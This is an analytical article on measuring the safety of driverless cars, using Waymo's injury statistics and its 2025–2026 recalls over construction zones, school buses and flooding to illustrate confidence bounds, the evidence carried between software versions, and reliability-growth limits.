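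People don't report some crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported when it calculates its benchmark for crashes with any injury. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in these crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury benchmark isn't adjusted this way, so underreporting cannot explain the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

Waymo's reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, which suggests that the reduction in injury crashes is not simply due to driverless cars sometimes travelling empty, with fewer people inside to injure. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who finds that consistent results across locations support the conclusions.

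The evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. None of the objections is enough to explain the difference.

### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. RAND's threshold for matching the human death rate was 275 million miles without a death. At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance and was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have reached it within a week.

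The distance alone does not meet the threshold, because Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes, explaining that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The count excludes crashes for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report and those in which nothing touched its car.

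At the human fatality rate RAND used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so a total of zero to three would not settle the comparison with human drivers. One death would raise the distance required at 95% confidence from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 710 million. RAND's human rate is also a national average that includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo advises against using such averages because crash rates differ greatly from place to place.

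Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes that had happened between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This suggests that the cars would prevent many ordinary fatal crashes. The simulation cannot measure deaths that only a driverless car would cause, such as the death of a pedestrian dragged by a car during a fallback maneuver.

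### New cities and road types

A fleet can have a low average crash rate while part of its driving is dangerous. Suppose the example vans cover 20 million miles, including 1 million in a new hilly district where their serious-injury crash rate is ten times the target. They would have a 37% chance of having no such crash there. If they had one there and none elsewhere, the best estimate of the whole fleet's rate would still be 0.5 per 10 million miles, half the target.

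Early driving in a new city provides little evidence about serious-injury crashes. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without one, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. By June, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, still without a serious-injury crash, and that chance had fallen to 15%. Waymo's claim that Atlanta is evidence of consistent safety is fair for airbag-deployment crashes and for injury crashes overall, which were already significantly below the human benchmark in March, but not yet for serious-injury crashes.

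The record contains even less evidence about other conditions. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven limited miles on them, and none of its current cities has much snow. More miles on dry city streets would not show how the cars handle a snow-covered freeway.

Engineers can carry over evidence about the features that two places share. Suppose the example vans brake hard for no reason three times per 100,000 miles near junctions and 0.5 times elsewhere. In their home city, where 20% of the mileage is near junctions, the average is:

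0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 per 100,000 miles

If 40% of the mileage in a new city is near junctions, the prediction is:

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 per 100,000 miles

The vans would exceed their limit of one episode per 100,000 miles in the new city, even if they behaved as they do at home. The engineers should fix the braking before expanding. If they still want to test the prediction, they could run a small supervised trial of 300,000 miles, which should produce four or five episodes. A count of 12 would be very unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the new city contains a condition that separating junctions from other roads does not capture.

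### New software and vehicles

Waymo combines results from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain estimates. It points out that recent versions account for much of the mileage because the fleet has grown. Its last two reports support this, showing that the cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. The total of serious-injury crashes implied by the reports stayed at three during that period, whereas human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. So the recent software also appears to be much safer than human drivers, although missing police reports could add crashes to the latest count.

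The example fleet drives too few miles between monthly updates to assess each version separately. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence can carry over from one version to the next. They add one belief to the method above, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and take the worst case consistent with both beliefs.

In the RAND example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matched human drivers. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further test miles. If φ is 99%, it needs 19 million, and if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another.

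Applied to the example vans, with 90% initial confidence and 20 million crash-free miles on the old version, the formula gives:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Crash-free miles needed on the new version | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | None |
| 95% | 3.7 million | 4 months |
| 90% | 10 million | 1 year |
| 80% | 18 million | 22 months |

The last two rows exceed the 7.5 million miles that a new system with 90% initial confidence would need with no earlier record. Zhao and colleagues explain that this happens because the calculation no longer includes 90% confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal, and instead uses a weaker belief about how it compares with the old one. If the engineers can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, they should include it in the calculation.

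Monthly updates are therefore practical only if the engineers can be about 97% confident that each one does no harm. They can replay recorded drives through the new software, including the 60 conditions seen exactly once, and compare its decisions with those of the old version. This would reveal many new faults, but it cannot test conditions missing from the recordings. Even if each of 12 updates has an independent 97% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of them makes the vans less safe is only 69%. Grouping small changes into fewer releases would give each version more miles and require fewer comparisons between versions.

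A new vehicle requires more caution than a routine update because its sensors and brakes may differ. Favarò and colleagues recommend additional reviews for a new sensor suite or base vehicle, and regulators can require them too. Waymo needed approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to use its new Zeekr vehicle without a driver, and the department approved a revised operating area for the service in November 2025, according to a filing by Waymo. A new van in the example fleet could begin on the old routes, where the engineers can compare its near misses with those of the existing vans before sending it anywhere new.

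## Respond when an unplanned condition appears

Even with a cautious release, the vans will sometimes meet conditions that nobody planned for. Suppose one of the example vans clips a pickup that a tow truck is pulling at an angle. The engineers' response has seven steps:

1. Contain the hazard by narrowing the ODD, so that the vans meet the condition less often.
2. Find the cause by replaying the recording through each part of the software.
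3. Decide which wider class of conditions the event belongs to.
4. Fix the behaviour for the whole class.
5. Test the fix on members of the class that nobody used to develop it.
6. Restore the withdrawn driving in steps.
7. Revise the risk estimate.

Containment comes first because the other steps can take months. If the vans meet 200 such pickups a year and the fix takes 90 days, they will meet about 49 more in that time. If four-fifths of the encounters happen on a few main roads and the operator takes the vans off those roads after one day, the vans will meet about 10 instead.

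The restriction needs a boundary that the vans can detect. They can follow a rule against certain roads because the roads are on the map, but a rule against driving near badly rigged tow trucks would require them to recognise a hazard they have just missed.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

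Despite those measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. At least one car was carrying passengers when it sped through the zone with police behind it (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (Transport Topics) reports that none of the 13 events caused a collision or injury.

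The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable: new software from 16 June, freeway driving again from 25 June, and the software on every driverless car by 29 June.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one, which could protect workers even after the car had wrongly entered the zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction zones and to let remote workers help more.

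According to the NHTSA filing, the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Fixing the first fault requires changing the car's priorities, while fixing the second requires better perception. Because the filing does not separate the two, outsiders cannot judge which fault the seven cars had or whether the fix addressed it.

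In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April instead of waiting for five more events. He acknowledges that Waymo has not disclosed whether it did. One event provides little evidence about a rate, but a car driving at speed where people may be working on the road is serious enough to justify a temporary restriction. A restriction on 12 April would have prevented the five events of 19 April, though riders in one city would have lost freeway service for a week.

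### What a quiet summer could show

Published accounts of Waymo's recalls mention no closed-lane event between 25 June and 1 October 2026. If none occurred in those 98 days, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of 3.0 / 98 per day, or about one event a month.

That limit is no lower than the rate before the fix. The cars had entered construction zones on three dates in roughly six months of public freeway service, or about once every two months. If the new software had changed nothing, the chance of 98 days without an event would have been about 20%. The true chance was somewhat lower, because the cars spent part of those six months off the freeways and the fleet was growing. The filing also describes no event during a longer period before the fix, between November 2025 and 11 April, although it mentions "other events" without giving dates.

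Waiting longer is an impractical way to test such a fix. Waymo would need 60 months without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, or one event every 20 months. Counting closures instead of days would be much more informative. If the cars had passed 3,000 closed lanes that summer without entering any, the 95% upper limit on the entry rate would be one per 1,000 closures. Waymo has not published such a count.

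The quiet period ended in October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day.

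Wilkins reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, three days after that update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". By 17 November Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

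Two days later Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, which covered 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its corrective action works, and the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. Waymo answers criticism by pointing out that nobody was hurt and that its cars crash less often than human drivers, but its published crash comparison leaves out freeways.

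### How wide a class to fix

After the Phoenix events, a developer could have defined the problem narrowly or broadly. The table shows which later events each definition would also have covered:

| Class of condition | Later events in the class |
|---|---|
| Closed ramps into planned construction zones | None of those described above |
| Freeway lanes closed with cones, planned or not | 18 May, 5 November, 9 November |
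| Any road space that people have temporarily closed | The highway patrol incident of 6 November |
| Any temporary instruction that overrides signs, lights or lane markings | A collision at an intersection |

The highway patrol was running a "traffic break", in which officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to stop anyone from passing. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car. The intersection collision led to a separate recall, also filed on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November.

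A wide class takes longer to test and can cause more unnecessary stops. For example, a car that treats every cone as a closure would stop for one that had fallen off a truck. The rule suggested earlier for counting categories also helps here. Two conditions belong together if the vehicle should respond to them in the same way and could fail for the same reason. A ramp closure and a row of cones meet the first part, because the car should stay out of both, but whether they meet the second depends on what causes the failure.

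Engineers can also group failures by cause, even when the scenes look nothing alike. If the Bay Area cars drove between cones to avoid some other hazard, one reasonable rule overrode a more important one. Waymo had already found a fault of that kind, involving school buses, in the autumn of 2025.

### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's software included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The car could then drive on to clear the way while the bus was still flashing its lights or extending its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September.

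Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. They sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, though no car had hit anyone.

An obvious way to contain the problem of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses was to keep them off the road at school times. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to do this, and on 24 November Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied. The district had documented 19 incidents by then. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district reported that five of them happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

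At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin approached a bus picking up pupils. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The hazard was the same as in the autumn, but the immediate cause was the worker's wrong answer, which the change to the software's priorities could not prevent.

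*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents came before the spring. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

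Waymo contained the flooding problem much faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, the company decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

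Weather and maps are only indirect signs of deep water, and they can miss a road flooded by a burst pipe on a dry day. Koopman counts floods, school buses and construction zones as three cases in which Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and more problems followed. The flood filing describes only one event, so it neither confirms nor refutes his account of that case. The construction zone filings strongly support his account, because the May events came less than a month after the April measures.

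### Unknown, underappreciated or badly handled

None of these conditions was exotic, and Waymo had probably listed most of them. *Known but badly handled* describes a hazard that a developer had listed and taken seriously, but against which its protection failed. The classifications below are inferences, since Waymo's filings do not describe its hazard list:

| Event | Evidence about what Waymo knew | Likely class |
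|---|---|---|
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Closures are ordinary, and the Phoenix ones were planned | Known but badly handled |
| Closed lanes after the June fix | Waymo had just recalled the fleet over them | Underappreciated |
| Flooded road | The car detected the water and slowed | Underappreciated |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The problem appeared when new software interacted with older features | Unknown interaction of known parts |
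| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The car asked a person exactly the right question | Known but badly handled |
| Traffic break | None published | Unclear |

After June, the closed lanes were a known hazard, although the road itself had not changed. Waymo had a fix, so the remaining mistake was to judge the risk low enough to resume freeway driving. For the flooded road, somebody may have judged that slowing down was enough to handle deep water. To guard against both errors, someone outside the team should challenge the risk estimate.

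### An upper limit on undiscovered hazards

If engineers remove each hazard the first time it appears, the hazards that remain tend to be the rare ones. The software reliability researchers Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield used this to derive a worst-case failure rate without needing to know how often each hazard occurs. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) summarises their result.

Suppose a hazard causes dangerous encounters at a rate of λ per mile. The probability that it is still undiscovered after T miles is e^(−λT), so the average rate of encounters it still causes is:

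λ × e^(−λT)

A common hazard adds little to the total because the vans have almost certainly met it already, and a very rare one adds little because they hardly ever meet it. The worst case lies between them, at λ = 1/T, where the expression equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. If the system started with N undiscovered hazards, their combined rate is therefore limited to:

average encounters per mile ≤ N / (eT)

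For the example fleet, with 50 hazards and 20 million miles, the limit is 50 / (2.718 × 20 million), or 0.92 dangerous encounters per million miles. That is up to 9 a year. Another 20 million miles would halve the limit.

After 300,000 miles, the limit for 50 hazards would be about 610 encounters a year, which is compatible with the earlier estimate of about 200 dangerous encounters from the categories seen exactly once. But the limit's accuracy depends on the value of N, and nobody can count undiscovered hazards. With 1,000 hazards instead of 50, the limit after the same 20 million miles would be 184 dangerous encounters a year. Engineers should therefore calculate the limit for several values of N and report the range.

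### Repairs that do not hold

The derivation assumes that traffic stays the same, that removing one hazard does not affect the others, and that every repair works the first time. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) calls the last assumption perfect debugging and defines it as removing a fault with certainty and without introducing a new one. Many models that predict how software improves during testing also assume this.

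Waymo's record contradicts both parts of that definition. The August 2025 release introduced a new hazard around school buses, and the June 2026 software did not stop cars from entering closed lanes.

An incomplete repair is a much simpler explanation for the October and November events than separate faults that nobody had seen before. Such faults could in theory have caused the events, but there would have to be many of them. By the same reasoning as above, one undiscovered fault has at most a 12.5% chance of staying hidden for 98 days and then appearing in the next 40. Cars entered closed lanes on at least three dates in the 40 days to 9 November, and it would take about 24 separate faults to produce that many on average, even if each had the full 12.5% chance.

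The formula can allow for failed repairs. If each attempt removes the hazard with probability q, the hazard disappears at a rate of qλ instead of λ, and the limit becomes:

average encounters per mile ≤ N / (qeT)

If only one repair in three works, the example fleet's limit rises from 9 encounters a year to about 28. The survey's modified limit, Nd/(eT), gives the same result if d is the average number of repair attempts needed per hazard.

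New hazards have a more lasting effect, because they stop the rate from falling towards zero. Suppose each of the fleet's 12 yearly updates introduces one hazard. With perfect repair, each hazard causes one encounter before the engineers remove it, so the fleet would eventually settle at 12 dangerous encounters a year, however many miles it drove. If only one repair in three worked, the figure would be 36. Once the rate had settled, testing updates more thoroughly would reduce the risk more than finding the last of the original hazards.

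### Restore the driving and revise the estimate

The engineers can use the vans' encounters with the condition after the fix to decide how quickly to allow the suspended driving again. Suppose the vans had entered coned-off lanes on city streets. The engineers would first build a few hundred closures on a test track and in simulation, with cone layouts, lighting and traffic that nobody had used to develop the fix. The vans would then drive past 300 real closures with a safety driver aboard. If no van entered a coned-off lane, the 95% upper confidence limit on the entry rate would be one per 100 closures.

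If each further stage has a third as many closures as the vans have already passed without an entry, the expected number of entries in that stage is at most one, at the same confidence. The first unsupervised stage would have 100 closures and the next 133. After eight stages the total would reach about 3,000. Any entry would show that the fix was incomplete, so the vans would return to the first step.

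When an assessor revises the risk estimate after a failure, the result depends on how finely they stated their initial beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), if those beliefs are too coarse, the worst-case calculation can treat any failure as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. If the assessor states both a probability that the software has no faults and beliefs about at least three ranges of failure rate, confidence can recover as the software runs without failing.

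The engineers also need an initial estimate of how likely the fix is to work. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's record, extended to include failures, puts the next attempt's chance of success at (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). Koopman counted three quick fixes, all of which failed, so the rule would give Waymo's June software a 20% chance of working. If the fix either worked completely or did nothing, the quiet summer would have raised that to about 56%, which is far too low to justify resuming freeway driving everywhere.

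That starting figure is probably too pessimistic, because Koopman chose cases that had gone wrong, and fixes that work rarely make the news. If 27 of Waymo's last 30 fixes had worked, the starting probability would be 88%, and it would have risen to 97% after the same quiet summer. Koopman asks what other quick fixes Waymo has made without a recall, and the answer would help show which figure is closer. The example fleet's engineers can keep a record of fixes from their first repair onward, noting the class each fix was meant to cover, the tests it passed and every later event in that class.
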